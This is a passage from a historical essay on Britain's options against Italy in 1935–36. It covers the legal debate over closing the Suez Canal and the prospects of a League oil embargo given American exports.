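| VII | No power may keep warships in the canal itself; each may station two at Port Said and Suez, unless it is at war |
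| IX | The Egyptian government must enforce the Convention, and must call on Turkey if it lacks the means |
| X and XI | The rulers of Turkey and Egypt may use their own forces to defend Egypt, but may not interfere with free use of the canal |

The Convention contained no exception for aggressors. It let a country at war send even its warships through, so it plainly allowed troopships too. In 1904 part of the Russian fleet used the canal on its way to fight Japan, which was then Britain's ally. The Russians broke the rule on taking coal but were not penalized, according to *Closing the Suez Canal* (1936), an editorial in New Zealand's Pahiatua Herald.

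The argument against closure ran as follows:

1. Britain and France had promised Italy and the other signatories free passage in war as well as peace.
2. The promise still bound them in 1935.
3. Italy was keeping the rules for using the canal.
4. Britain and France therefore could not lawfully stop Italian ships there.

### The argument from Article 20

Geoffrey Mander, a Liberal MP, attacked the second step. Under Article 20 of the Covenant, League members accepted it as "abrogating all obligations or understandings inter se which are inconsistent" with its terms, *inter se* meaning between themselves. Mander told the Commons on 7 June that this overrode the Convention. Spelled out, his argument was:

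1. League members had agreed that the Covenant cancelled any conflicting obligations between them.
2. Article 16 obliged them to act against a member that went to war in breach of the Covenant.
3. Letting that member's army through the canal would conflict with Article 16.
4. If Italy attacked Ethiopia, Britain and France would therefore no longer owe it free passage.

Mander had some professional support. Hoskins (1943) notes in *The Suez Canal as an International Waterway* that the *Law Times* expressed a similar view in July 1935. At the end of September, the Manawatu Times' *Can Suez Canal Be Closed?* (1935) reported that many international lawyers thought Article 20 could cancel the Convention.

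The third step is the weak one. Article 16 covered trade, finance and dealings between citizens, but did not mention passage through a canal. An Italian ship sailing from Naples to Massawa went from one Italian port to another and need not have traded with anybody on the way. A supporter of closure could have replied that the canal company was selling Italy a service, and that its French and British staff were dealing with the aggressor every time they took a troopship through. That would be a reasonable ground for forbidding the staff to handle Italian ships, but it is less clear that it would justify a blockade.

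The peace treaties also weakened Mander's case. The Treaty of Versailles, which contained the Covenant, recognised that the Convention remained in force. Hoskins cites Articles 152 and 282, along with Article 89 of the Treaty of Lausanne of 1923. The Spectator (1935) concluded on 6 September that the Convention and the Covenant were consistent and that Article 20 had cancelled nothing. This is good evidence but not quite decisive, because the two could have coexisted for years and come into conflict only when one League member used the canal to invade another. Still, the drafters at Versailles could have written an exception for that case but did not.

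Another limit of Article 20 was that it cancelled obligations only between League members. Germany had signed the Convention but had since left the League, so even if Britain no longer owed Italy free passage, it was still bound by its promise to Germany not to interfere with the canal. Wilson's side therefore had the stronger argument about the canal itself.

The Spectator argued that Britain had no right to shut the canal but could, in the right conditions, stop Italian ships from reaching it. A breach of the Covenant was an act of war against every member, and the paper held that this would justify intercepting the offender's ships anywhere, including at the entrance to the canal or in the Strait of Gibraltar. Mander had suggested much the same in June, saying that the League could act in the Gulf of Suez or the Red Sea if it would not act in the canal.

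The Convention restricted where Britain could stop Italian ships but did not protect them everywhere, and Britain had a precedent from 1914. The German steamer *Gutenfels* was sheltering at Port Said when the First World War began, and she ignored a deadline to leave. In October an Egyptian crew boarded her and sailed her out of territorial waters, where a British vessel seized her. Hoskins recounts that her owners demanded her return, arguing that the Convention made Port Said a neutral port. But Britain was already at war with Germany when it seized the ship, while no League member had declared war on Italy in 1935. To use the same method, Britain would have had to treat Italy as an enemy at sea.

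### What ministers told Parliament

Mander first asked about the canal on 15 May 1935. He wanted to know whether Britain had spoken to Italy about its obligations over the canal and British ports if Italy went to war in breach of its treaties. Sir John Simon, Hoare's predecessor as Foreign Secretary, said it had not. According to Hansard, he said he had "no reason to suppose" that the Italians were unaware of those obligations, but he did not say what they were.

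On 5 June Mander asked Eden whether the government had drawn Italy's attention to Article 20 and its effect on the Convention. Eden answered "No, Sir". Mander then asked for an assurance that ministers were not overlooking the point, and Hansard records the same answer. Eden may have meant that they were not overlooking it, but his reply, taken literally, refused the assurance. Two days later he closed the debate in which Attlee, Mander and Wilson had argued about the canal, without mentioning the canal himself.

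On 20 December, eleven weeks into the war, Mander suggested that the League and the United States seek an advisory opinion on Italy's position from the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague. Viscount Cranborne, a junior Foreign Office minister, replied that "no useful purpose would be served". Mander asked whether the League had considered this aspect of the matter at all, and Cranborne said he believed it had not (Hansard).

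None of these ministers cited an opinion from the law officers, the government's senior legal advisers, or said that the Convention prevented Britain from closing the canal. They may have had a sensible reason to be vague, since Mussolini was said to fear closure and a ruling that it was illegal would have removed a useful threat. But the threat was much weaker by December, because Hoare had told the Commons in October that military sanctions were not part of British policy. A ruling in Mander's favour, on the other hand, would have left ministers to justify keeping the canal open on other grounds.

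### The company, the Egyptian government and the garrison

The Suez Canal Company ran the canal under an Egyptian concession that lasted until 1968. The company was legally Egyptian, but its headquarters were in Paris and 21 of its 32 directors were French. Many people in Britain thought their government owned a majority of the shares, but in June 1935 The Spectator pointed out that the government owned about seven-sixteenths and had ten directors. Britain could not outvote the French, so it could not order the company on its own to turn Italian ships away. In early November a company official said that closing the canal was impossible under the Convention, according to the New Zealand Herald.

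The Egyptian government had a better legal claim to control the canal, which ran through its territory and was subject to its laws. But the Convention required it to keep the canal open, and Egypt did not belong to the League, so Article 16 imposed no duty on it. Egypt also shared a border with Italian Libya. Wilson argued that closure would place "an intolerable strain" on the Egyptians, who would be breaking a series of international agreements for the sake of an organisation they had not joined. This was a serious objection, although with British troops stationed in the country, the Egyptian government was hardly free to ignore London's wishes.

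Britain had the soldiers and ships to close the canal regardless of the company's views. In a paper written after the First World War, in the Qatar Digital Library's *Printed papers on the political situation and military policy in Egypt*, the Naval Staff found that Britain had only minor influence over the canal unless it took "complete physical control of the waterway and its banks", and that doing so would infringe Egypt's neutrality and Article IV of the Convention. The paper was not a formal legal opinion, but it shows that British officials had seen the legal difficulty long before Italy threatened Ethiopia.

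Even a cooperative company would have had trouble deciding which ships to stop. Refusing every ship under the Italian flag would have been fairly easy, but Italy could have hired foreign ships to carry its supplies, and somebody would then have had to search neutral vessels for munitions. Wilson expected the company's French administrators to be given this job and to find it intolerable.

### Italian traffic and tolls

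Italy's traffic through the canal almost tripled in a year. The *News-Chronicle*, a London newspaper, attributed the increase to war activities, according to Papers Past's *Canal Dues Reduced* (1936). Hansard (1936) gives the government's rough estimate of what Italian shipping paid, but misprints the last year as 1933.

| | 1934 | 1935 | January–March 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian net tonnage | 2,089,000 | 6,077,000 | – |
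| Estimated Italian dues | £700,000 | £2,000,000 | £700,000 |

The extra four million tons are evidence of how heavily Italy's campaign depended on the canal. Italy rose from fourth place among the canal's users to second, behind Britain. The figure is not the weight of supplies sent to Africa, because net tonnage measures the space in a ship that can earn money, and a round trip counted twice.

Most of the toll money came from charges on ships. The separate toll on soldiers who went south from February to November 1935 came to only about £165,000 at the rate used for League contributions in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1936). The Pahiatua Herald's editorial suggested that Italy owed the canal company a huge debt, which might give grounds for barring Italian ships. Cranborne later told the Commons that the company did not give credit (Hansard), so this pretext was probably not available.

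### The voyage round the Cape

Closing the canal would have lengthened the sea route to Eritrea but not cut it off. The table compares the two routes, using approximate distances, for a cargo ship that steams at 10 knots, carries 5,000 tons and spends ten days in port at each end. The last line shows how many such ships Italy would have needed to deliver 100,000 tons, or twenty shiploads, a month.

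| Naples to Massawa | Through the canal | Round the Cape |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (nautical miles) | 2,150 | 10,500 |
| Days at sea, one way | 9 | 44 |
| Days for a round trip, with time in port | 38 | 108 |
| Ships needed | 25 | 72 |

The distance is almost five times as great, but the journey requires not quite three times as many ships, because time in port is the same on either route. Italy would have needed 47 more ships to maintain this modest flow of supplies, and about twice that number to maintain 200,000 tons a month. A ship that left Naples on the day of closure would also have reached Massawa five weeks later than expected. Until then, the army would have had to live on its stocks and the cargo of ships that had already passed through the canal.

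Refuelling would have made the Cape route harder. A ship taking it would have burned nearly five times as much fuel per voyage, and many of the ports on the way belonged to countries applying sanctions. Mander had said in June that Britain could not let Italian troopships use its African ports if Italy was the aggressor. The Manawatu Times noted that Italian supply ships could also be stopped at the Strait of Gibraltar. Closing both passages would have left Italy with no sea route from home to its army, but closing either would have required force.

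Italy already had men and stores in East Africa, so its forces there could have gone on fighting for some time after a closure. They probably could not have kept up the same pace for months, because their lorries, aircraft and artillery needed constant supplies from Italy.

Closure would have been more effective earlier. Fewer than a third of the soldiers who went south between February and November had passed the canal by early July, so a closure around the time of Attlee's speech would have kept most of the army out of Africa. The New Zealand Herald reported that Hector Bywater, a naval writer, regarded closure as the most effective deterrent to an invasion, though he scorned its advocates as "bloodthirsty pacifists". But Article 16, which gave Britain its best legal case for stopping Italian ships, did not apply until Italy went to war, and by then much of the army had already arrived.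 The public warning that Attlee wanted in June might have avoided this problem, because Britain could have threatened closure before it had any right to carry it out.

### Why closure never reached the agenda

Italy objected to closure early. On 16 June 1935, nine days after the Commons debate, the journalist Virginio Gayda, who often wrote on behalf of the Italian government, declared in the *Giornale d'Italia* that any nation would regard closing the canal as "an explicit act of hostility". The Ashburton Guardian's *Canal and Straits* (1935) reported the warning. Gayda added that if the League could close the canal and the Strait of Gibraltar to enforce sanctions, both must come under international control. This was a shrewd argument to make to Britain, which had troops beside the canal and a fortress overlooking the strait.

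His warning was better founded than Italy's later threats over oil, because Italy had a treaty right to use the canal but no right to buy oil from anyone. Wilson, who did not speak for Mussolini, also thought closure would be "practically tantamount to a declaration of war".

Hoare gave the government's fullest explanation on 22 October. He told the Commons that the difference between economic and military sanctions was "that between a boycott and a war". He asked those who wanted to block the canal whether Britain should do it alone. He said that no collective agreement existed for such a step, and that it might turn the Ethiopian war into a European one. Hansard records no mention of the Constantinople Convention in this answer.

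Hoare appealed to collective agreement, but he said in the same speech that Geneva had never discussed military sanctions and that Britain had never even proposed them to France, so other governments had been given nothing to agree to. The Labour speaker who opened the debate of 6 May 1936 made a similar complaint about sanctions in general, saying that every proposal Britain had made publicly at Geneva had gone through and that ministers had never tested whether the others would refuse a complete boycott (Hansard). He may have been too optimistic about the canal, since agreeing to stop trade is much easier than agreeing to risk a naval battle.

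An oil embargo was easier to keep under discussion than closure of the canal. It would only have lengthened the existing list of banned exports, and several oil-producing countries would have shared the cost. Closure would not have extended any existing sanction, and only Britain and France, which had privately ruled out military measures in September, could realistically have enforced it. Smith finds in the cabinet minutes that ministers wanted to learn whether the League could contain aggression without military force. An oil embargo was worth debating as part of that experiment, but closing the canal would have meant admitting that the experiment had failed.

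Britain also had its own reasons to respect the Convention, so its appeal to the law was not simply a pretext. British ships made up 54 per cent of the canal's tonnage in 1934, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Suez Canal* (1935), and the British navy expected to use the canal in any war with Japan. A precedent for shutting out a country that the League had condemned might one day have hurt Britain more than anyone.

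The legal case against closing the canal was respectable and convenient, but the government would probably have left the canal open without it, because ministers were not prepared to use force. If the Convention had been the main obstacle, they would have had good reason to find out whether Article 20 removed it, and to consider stopping Italian ships at sea instead. They declined to seek a ruling, and Hoare's objections to closing the canal also applied to a blockade off Gibraltar, which the Convention did not cover.

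### The campaign of April 1936

Demands for closure returned when Ethiopia was close to defeat. In late April 1936 the Earl of Lytton announced that the League of Nations Union, a British organisation that campaigned for the League, would urge the government to close the canal and stop Italy from exploiting its victories. Some people in Geneva thought that closure, although late, would at least show that further sanctions were possible. In Rome, Senator Davanzati wrote in *La Tribuna* that Italy would answer warlike acts with warlike acts, as it had said in September. According to the *New Zealand Herald*, the *Times* correspondent in Rome reported that Italians were increasingly talking in private about war with Britain.

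By then the Ethiopian army had already lost, and closing the canal could not save it. Closure could still have trapped several hundred thousand Italians far from home, and Britain might have used this to bargain over the peace. But Britain would have had to threaten Mussolini just after he had won the war, having refused to do so while the outcome was in doubt.

On 6 May, the day after Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Conservative MP Vyvyan Adams asked Eden to seek the League's authority to keep Italian ships out of the canal. Eden told him to wait for that afternoon's debate. Adams asked why the British fleet had been in the eastern Mediterranean for six months if not for this purpose, and Sir William Brass objected that closure would lead to a European war (Hansard). Later that month another MP asked Baldwin to appoint a commission on how to keep future aggressors from using the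 canal for war. Baldwin did not think it "would achieve any useful purpose" (Hansard).

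## Whether American oil would have defeated an embargo

Britain could have joined an oil embargo without stopping any ships, but League members could withhold only their own oil. If American companies had sold Italy as much oil as the members withheld, Italy would merely have changed suppliers.

Ministers rarely set out the whole objection, but it comes to five steps:

1. The League could not bind the United States.
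2. American companies could replace the oil that members stopped selling.
3. They would do so, because their government would not stop them.
4. Italy could therefore carry on the war.
5. A failed embargo would cost members their oil trade and expose the League's weakness, so it was better not to impose one.

The objection that American oil would have defeated an embargo is hard to reconcile with Hoare's warning that an oil sanction was dangerous because it would be effective. If American oil was going to make the embargo harmless, Mussolini had much less reason to fight over it. A minister could believe both things, since a proud dictator might attack even over an ineffective embargo. But a minister who was confident that the Americans would replace the lost oil had less reason to fear a desperate Italy.

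### Neutrality law and the moral embargo

On 31 August 1935, five weeks before the invasion, the United States passed its first Neutrality Act to keep itself out of foreign wars. Once the President proclaimed that a war existed, the Act banned exports of "arms, ammunition, and implements of war" to every country fighting in it, whether attacker or victim. It also let him warn Americans that they travelled on those countries' ships at their own risk. President Franklin Roosevelt put both provisions into effect on 5 October.

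According to the State Department's *Italian Conquest of Ethiopia*, oil was not an implement of war, and the government had no statutory authority to stop its export. Roosevelt and Hull, his Secretary of State, therefore tried public persuasion, the "moral embargo". On 5 October Roosevelt warned that anyone who traded with either side did so at their own risk. On 30 October he said he did not believe Americans would want "abnormally increased profits" from selling materials that prolonged the war (Roosevelt (1935), *Statement Against Profiteering in Italian-Ethiopian War*). On 15 November Hull put oil first in a list of "essential war materials", ahead of copper, trucks, tractors and scrap metal, and said that the growing trade in them was contrary to government policy (State Department (1935), *Statement by the Secretary of State, November 15, 1935*).

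Officials had a few ways to add pressure. In mid-November the State Department told American consulates in Italy to stop promoting trade. It also objected to the tanker *Ulysses* taking fuel oil to Italy, arguing that ships on which the government held mortgages or liens should not run the risks of wartime trade. The Italian ambassador, Augusto Rosso, protested, and in December the Departments of State and Commerce let the ship sail, according to the State Department's *List of Papers* for 1935. After Hull met reporters on 23 November, a cable in Papers Past's *American Trade with Italy* reported that the government's general policy was to compare exports of "war essentials" with normal trade and press the exporters if the amounts looked excessive.

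Rosso had complained to Hull the day before that the American statements applied to both sides in theory but hurt only Italy in practice, and that limiting trade would break a commercial treaty of 1871 and be an "unfriendly act". Hull replied that Italy had signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, and could hardly insist that others supply it with war materials. Since it protested, the Italian government evidently thought in November that the moral embargo might work.

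### What the State Department would not tell the League

League members wanted to know what the United States would do if they banned oil, but Hull tried to keep them from asking. In a US State Department telegram of 9 October, he told his delegation in Geneva that an invitation to join a sanctions committee would be unnecessary and, for the time being, inadvisable. Eight days later he asked American officials there to prevent newspaper reports that foreign governments were about to seek his cooperation. They were to explain, casually and unofficially, that the United States was acting separately from all other governments and peace organisations (US State Department).

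The question became more pressing in early November, when the Committee of Eighteen was preparing to add oil, coal, iron and steel to the list. James Dunn, who ran the State Department's Western European division, told Hugh Wilson, the American representative in Geneva, by telephone that the President probably had no legal power to stop exports other than arms. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of Western European Affairs (Dunn)* records that he told Wilson it was "extremely important" for the League not to ask about specific commodities. Wilson had already raised the matter with several leading members of the Co-ordination Committee. Dunn also asked whether the committee could address any letter to Wilson, as minister to Switzerland, and not to the Secretary of State.

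At the end of November Stevenson, the head of the British delegation to a League experts' committee, asked the American consul, Gilbert, for the American position on oil. Gilbert answered that his government could not take a "position" on matters that were solely the League's, and referred him to its public statements. Around the same time Rosso asked Hull about rumours that the United States had an understanding with the League. Hull replied, "This is all bosh". He said that acting separately from the League was satisfying both the peace campaigners and the administration's bitterest critics, and avoiding a quarrel like the one over League membership in 1920 (State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*).

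A British minister therefore had no American promise to rely on, and had good reason to think that Roosevelt could not legally give one. But he had a series of public statements that all favoured limiting the trade. The best test of their value was what American companies shipped.

### The trade figures

Hansard gives American exports of crude oil and liquid oil products for the last five months of 1934 and 1935, in barrels.

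| Month | To Italy, 1934 | To Italy, 1935 | To Italian Africa, 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 54,471 | 249,944 | 15,143 |
| September | 102,442 | 169,236 | 48 |
| October | 21,486 | 501,776 | 25,777 |
| November | 94,018 | 596,772 | 111,246 |
| December | 75,674 | 990,485 | 69,429 |
| Total | 348,091 | 2,508,213 | 221,643 |

Exports to Italy rose to seven times their level of the year before. Exports to Italian Africa rose to 221,643 barrels, from 44 in the same months of 1934.

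A tonne of average crude fills roughly 7.3 barrels of 159 litres each, so December's exports to Italy weighed about 136,000 tonnes. The true figure could be anywhere from 115,000 to 150,000, because petrol is lighter than crude and fuel oil is heavier. The League experts estimated that Italy used about 3.5 million tonnes of oil in 1935, or 292,000 tonnes a month. American companies therefore shipped nearly half of what Italy used in a month in December, before any League member had stopped selling. From 1931 to 1934 they had supplied only about 6 per cent of Italy's oil imports, according to the Pahiatua Herald's *Italy's Oil Stocks* (1936).

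This is strong evidence for the second step of the objection. Companies that could increase their monthly sales thirteenfold in a year could probably have increased them further, since Italy was a small customer by American standards. The moral embargo had no visible effect at first. Exports grew by two-thirds between November, when Hull made his statement, and December, though some of the December cargoes may have fulfilled older contracts.

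Exports had fallen by March 1936, when American companies shipped 170,655 barrels to Italy, or about 23,000 tonnes, according to Hansard (1936). This was 83 per cent less than in December, though still more than twice the monthly average for late 1934. Government pressure may have worked after a delay, but Italy may also have filled its tanks, and it was running short of gold to pay for more. The March figure reached the Commons only in June, after the war had ended. During the winter, ministers could see only that the trade was growing rapidly.

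### The Committee of Experts

The League's technical study of an oil embargo appeared in February 1936, three months after the Committee of Eighteen had accepted the ban in principle. The experts made no recommendation. According to Gilbert's summary, they found that Italy's stocks, including oil already on its way, would last three to three and a half months. They also found that an embargo by all the members represented on the Co-ordination Committee would be effective if the United States limited its exports to their normal level before 1935. If the members acted alone, they would only make Italy's purchases "more difficult and expensive".

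To meet the experts' condition, the United States would only have had to return its oil trade with Italy to its old level. It would not have had to join the embargo or stop selling oil, because its usual 6 per cent of Italy's imports was too little to keep the country running. The condition was practically the same policy as the moral embargo, in which Roosevelt and Hull were already asking American companies to return to that level, but nobody could make the companies comply.

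A ban on transport had similar limits. If members forbade their tankers to carry oil to Italy, the experts thought Italian tankers could meet about half of the country's needs and foreign ones the rest, with more difficulty and at greater cost. They judged that the most workable ban would stop members' tankers from sailing to Italy and forbid their sale to countries outside the embargo. They could not say how hard it would be to apply this to ships already on charter, and they pointed to the large tanker fleets of the United States and Germany. American oil also had to travel much further than Romanian oil, so each Italian tanker would have delivered less of it in a year.

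Oil might also have reached Italy from Venezuela, a League member. About 80 per cent of Venezuela's oil reached its customers through the Netherlands West Indies, where the Dutch authorities could control it. Most of the rest went to the United States, but the experts saw no reason why Venezuela could not ship more oil directly, or why Italy could not refine it. Venezuela was not applying Proposals III and IV, and Gilbert heard that the experts' draft had mentioned this until the Venezuelan representative objected.

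The estimates were still changing a few days before the report came out. On 8 February the experts were working with annual consumption of 2 to 2.5 million tonnes, stocks of 500,000 tonnes, and an Italian tanker fleet able to carry 75 per cent of requirements (Gilbert). The final report raised consumption to 3.5 million tonnes and lowered the tankers' share to 50 per cent. These changes made little difference to the tankers' capacity, which comes to between 1.5 and 1.9 million tonnes a year on the earlier figures and 1.75 million on the later ones. Stocks in Italy come to between two and three months' use on either set of figures. The change in consumption matters more for judging the American contribution, because December's shipments would have met between 65 and 80 per cent of the earlier, lower estimate.

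The delegates drew different conclusions from the experts' figures. On 6 February a member of the British delegation predicted to Gilbert that the figures would show that an embargo would be ineffective unless countries outside the League limited their sales. Gómez, the Mexican who chaired the experts, was furious when the British began to say that an embargo was impracticable on these figures. He told Gilbert that the British had urged him to campaign for an embargo and had now "let him down". The British were right if American companies went on selling freely, but the experts had also found that an embargo would work if those companies returned to their normal level of sales.

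### How long Italy's oil would have lasted

The experts estimated Italy's oil stocks in December 1935 at 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes or more, according to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, an economic study of what coal and oil embargoes might have done. The next table shows how long those stocks would have lasted if every supplier except the United States had stopped selling and Italy had kept using oil at the 1935 rate.

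| American exports to Italy per month | Monthly shortfall | Stocks run out after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 292,000 tonnes | 2.4–2.7 months |
| 9,500 tonnes (average for late 1934) | 282,000 tonnes | 2.5–2.8 months |
| 23,000 tonnes (March 1936) | 269,000 tonnes | 2.6–3.0 months |
| 136,000 tonnes (December 1935) | 156,000 tonnes | 4.5–5.1 months |

In late November, Geneva correspondents expected an embargo to start in mid-December. If it had, and American exports had been at their 1934 level, Italy would have exhausted its stocks in early March. With exports at the December level, the stocks would have lasted until May, when Italian troops entered Addis Ababa. The American decision therefore made a difference of about two months, a period that included the decisive battles. American companies could have made up the entire shortfall by roughly doubling their December sales, if Italy had found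 the tankers and the money.

But these dates are for the whole country, and the army needed only a small part of the oil. The experts estimated that the forces in the theatre of war used 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month, or 7 to 10 per cent of the total. At that rate, stocks of 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes would have supplied them for 23 to 40 months, and the war lasted seven. If Mussolini had put the army first, as he surely would have, Italian motorists, hauliers and factories would have run short long before the troops at the front did. Ristuccia concludes that the army had enough fuel to win, whatever the embargo did to industry.

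This calculation probably overstates the army's safety a little. The figure for the theatre of war presumably leaves out fuel for the ships that brought supplies from Italy, and for the fleet and aircraft that Mussolini needed at home while Britain had a fleet at Alexandria. The stocks were also a mixture of products, including fuel oil, which aircraft could not use. Still, even a force using three times the estimate could have fought for at least seven months.

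Mussolini's remark to Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week therefore cannot be literally true. Many writers have relied on the remark, which comes from the memoirs of Paul Schmidt, Hitler's interpreter. Mussolini may have been exaggerating the danger to make his victory look bolder. He may also have meant that he would have given in as soon as he saw a shortage coming. A dictator facing petrol rationing, a shrinking gold reserve and an unfinished war might have done so, but one conversation recalled in a memoir is thin evidence for it. The remark suggests that Mussolini had been afraid of an embargo, but it is much weaker evidence of whether one would have stopped his army.

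The *Manchester Guardian* made the opposite mistake in February 1936. It argued from the experts' figures that if the League had banned oil along with the other goods in November, the war might by then have been within a fortnight of its end (Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions*). But the experts had estimated when an embargo would take full effect, not when the army would stop fighting. Their estimate does show that the delay mattered, because an embargo imposed in mid-November would have taken full effect in late February or early March, while the outcome of the war was still open. One imposed on 12 February, the day of the report, would not have done so until the second half of May.

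### A model of the embargo

Ristuccia also tried to estimate what an embargo on crude oil would have done to Italian industry. Using monthly data from January 1930 to December 1935, Ristuccia modelled how the amount of crude used per unit of industrial output changed with the price of crude compared with wages, the price of other imports, and the amount of industrial plant compared with output. The model also accounts for the seasons, international tension from August 1935, and the expectation of oil sanctions in November and December 1935.

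Ristuccia used these relationships to work out how much crude Italy would have wanted in the spring of 1936. He assumed that the embargo began in November, that every country except the United States and Germany joined it, and that Italy had about two months' stocks, so industry would have felt the shortage from March. In a second version, the Italian government doubles the price of crude relative to wages to make industry use less. The government could realistically have done this, because it had taken over oil imports in October 1935 and had a good deal of control over wages.

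| Estimated demand for crude (tonnes) | March | April | May | June | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At actual prices | 22,940 | 8,400 | 31,656 | 0 | 15,749 |
| With the relative price doubled | 11,255 | 5,109 | 23,104 | 0 | 9,867 |

Ristuccia compares this demand with a "peace-time supply" of 11,415 tonnes a month from the United States. At actual prices, this supply would have met 72 per cent of demand, and industrial output would have fallen by 28 per cent. If the price had doubled, the same supply would have covered average demand, and output would have contracted only in May. Ristuccia calls this contraction slight, but Italy would have been more than a fifth short of crude that month even if it had saved its surplus from March and April.

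The answer depends on what counts as normal trade. The figure of 11,415 tonnes is the most American crude that Italy received in any one month of the period, August 1934. Italian statistics record no other American crude between July 1934 and June 1935. The average from January 1930 to October 1935 was only about 2,000 tonnes a month, and Ristuccia estimates that industrial output would have fallen by 80 per cent if American companies had kept to that. The effect of an American promise to sell no more than usual could therefore have ranged from mild inconvenience to the collapse of Italian industry. The high figure was plausible, since American companies shipped 86,481 barrels of crude, about 11,800 tonnes, to Italy in March 1936.

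The model has serious weaknesses. It predicts that Italy would have wanted no crude at all in June 1936, which is hard to believe, and this zero pulls down the averages. Without June, the fall in output would be about 46 per cent instead of 28 at actual prices, and still about 13 per cent at double the price. The monthly estimates also vary so much that no single one is very reliable.

More importantly, the model covers only crude oil. Italy imported about 220,000 tonnes of crude in 1935 and produced another 16,000, together less than 7 per cent of the 3.5 million tonnes of oil that the experts thought it used. Italy had little refining capacity and bought most of its oil as finished products, which Ristuccia left out because modelling them would have required too many guesses. In the year to June 1935 the United States supplied between 2 and 12 per cent of Italy's imported petrol each month,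 but between 59 and 90 per cent of its imported lubricants. The model's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a full oil embargo. Ristuccia's broader conclusion, that League members acting alone would have failed and that the American attitude was decisive, agrees with the experts' and does not depend on the model.

### What a leaky embargo could still have done

An embargo might still have hurt Italy even if American companies had replaced all the lost oil. The experts expected it to make oil more expensive, which would have drained Italy's shrinking gold reserve faster. Coulondre had defended the ban on iron ore in much the same way. In February, the *Daily Herald* argued from the experts' report that an embargo would make the war more difficult and expensive even without American cooperation.

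The extra cost might not have been large or lasting. An official Italian index of oil prices rose by 41 per cent between June and November 1935, partly because traders expected an embargo and partly because the government raised taxes on oil. Ristuccia argues that high prices would have attracted more American sellers until the premium disappeared. The economist Charles Kindleberger later wrote, mistakenly, that this had happened, with small American firms hiring tankers to break the League's oil sanctions. The League never imposed oil sanctions, as Ristuccia points out, but high prices did give American firms an incentive to sell to Italy.

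A leaky embargo would also have hurt the countries imposing it. Their companies would have lost sales to American competitors. The *Daily Telegraph* predicted that American shippers would take full advantage, creating "a new cause of friction and ill-will", even though nobody was thinking of a blockade. If the war had gone on as before, Mussolini could have boasted that he had beaten the League's strongest economic weapon.

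League members did have some leverage over American companies. In November the *Daily Mail* reported that some sanctioning states were threatening to move their orders from Standard Oil and other firms to Romania, Russia and other countries applying sanctions. In February the *Manchester Guardian*'s Geneva correspondent relayed the opinion that the United States would discourage abnormal exports for fear of losing the sanctioning states' orders permanently. Both reports are second-hand, and the companies also had interests in Italy. But Italy's wartime orders would end with the war, so the companies had reason to protect their regular sales to countries like Britain.

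The doubt about American oil was reasonable as far as the fourth step. Nobody could have guaranteed that an embargo by League members alone would stop the Italian army, and the export figures gave good grounds for expecting that it would not. The fifth step is much weaker because it depends on the assumptions that the embarrassment of a partial failure was worse than letting members' own companies go on supplying oil for the invasion, and that American policy would stay the same whatever the League did.

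### Geneva and Washington wait for each other

American policy was not fixed. After Roosevelt addressed Congress on 3 January 1936, it began to consider a new neutrality bill that could have limited exports of oil and other war materials to peacetime levels. League members decided to wait for the result. A French Foreign Office official told the American ambassador on 9 January that he expected little or no action in Geneva until Congress had decided on the law, and delegates there were still following the bill closely two weeks later, according to the State Department's *List of Papers* for 1936. The *Daily Telegraph* recalled that Baldwin had once refused to commit Britain to extreme sanctions until he knew what the United States would do (Papers Past's *Press Comment on Roosevelt's Speech*).

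Hugh Wilson wrote to Hull on 27 January that he doubted League states would impose the embargo unless they felt that American oil would not replace what they cut off. He thought that if the United States curtailed its shipments, members would find an embargo "not only expedient, but morally imperative" (Wilson (1936), in *The Minister in Switzerland (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*). He nevertheless hoped that the League would not make its dependence on Congress obvious, and some influential people in Geneva agreed.

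The State Department had told Wilson in November that American action might follow a League embargo. In the same telephone call in which he asked that the League make no enquiries, Dunn said that League members might one day ban a commodity and leave the United States as Italy's chief supplier. Americans would then be visibly prolonging the war, and he expected "a revulsion of feeling" that would bring about "strong independent action" by the government. This was the most encouraging hint that any American official gave, but Dunn said it was for Wilson and Gilbert alone, which meant that the League governments that needed to hear it were not supposed to be told.

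The League and the United States thus each had a reason to let the other go first. If League members acted alone, American oil could replace theirs. If the United States acted alone, Italy could return to the suppliers that had provided about 94 per cent of its imports before 1935. Roosevelt also had to avoid appearing to follow the League. In January the *News-Chronicle*'s Paris correspondent reported a French belief that he wanted to restrict oil before the League's next meeting for this reason, and that the League's failure to act in December had intensely irritated Washington. The report was third-hand, and Hull would certainly have denied it.

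In February the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted to extend the existing Act to May 1937 without adding oil or any limit on war materials. Italian-Americans had been lobbying members of Congress, although Rosso denied any involvement. In the same week as the vote, the League's experts reported that the success of an embargo depended on the United States. American commentators said that the report merely "passes the buck back to America".

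It is hard to say whether a League embargo would have changed the vote. The *Manchester Guardian* thought it would strengthen Americans who did not want their country to supply an unjust war, and the *Daily Herald* said only swift action could win American cooperation. Dunn's forecast supports both papers, but he was predicting public feeling and did not say what the government could do without a new law. Many members of Congress also wanted above all to stay out of other people's wars. The senators' refusal in February shows only what they would do while League members were still selling oil to Italy.

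Roosevelt signed the extended Act on 29 February. It added a ban on loans to governments at war, but he admitted that limits on war materials had "not been the subject of legislation", and he could only repeat his appeal to keep exports near their peacetime level (Roosevelt (1936), in *Statement by President Roosevelt, February 29, 1936*). That same morning, Eden told the Dominion representatives that the British cabinet had decided to support an oil sanction. Dulanty asked whether its effect in the United States was a matter of conjecture, and Eden agreed that it was. The cabinet hoped that standing firm on oil would win back some of the American respect Britain had lost over the Hoare–Laval plan. Ministers had less reason than in December to expect help from Congress, but they were now prepared to act without it.

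## How ready the Royal Navy was

Naval weakness had been one of the main arguments for caution in August 1935. But on 29 February 1936, when Eden told the Dominion representatives that Britain would support an oil sanction, he also told them it had decided to move two of its ships out of the Mediterranean, according to Dulanty's account in Documents on Irish Foreign Policy. Dulanty called this news "exceedingly secret and confidential". It was an odd decision for a government that thought its navy too weak to face Italy.

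People who said the navy was not ready could have meant that Britain would lose a war with Italy, that it would win but lose ships it could not spare, or that it could not protect its harbours and airfields in the first few weeks. Guns and aircraft could make a harbour safer within months, but replacing a lost battleship would take about four years.

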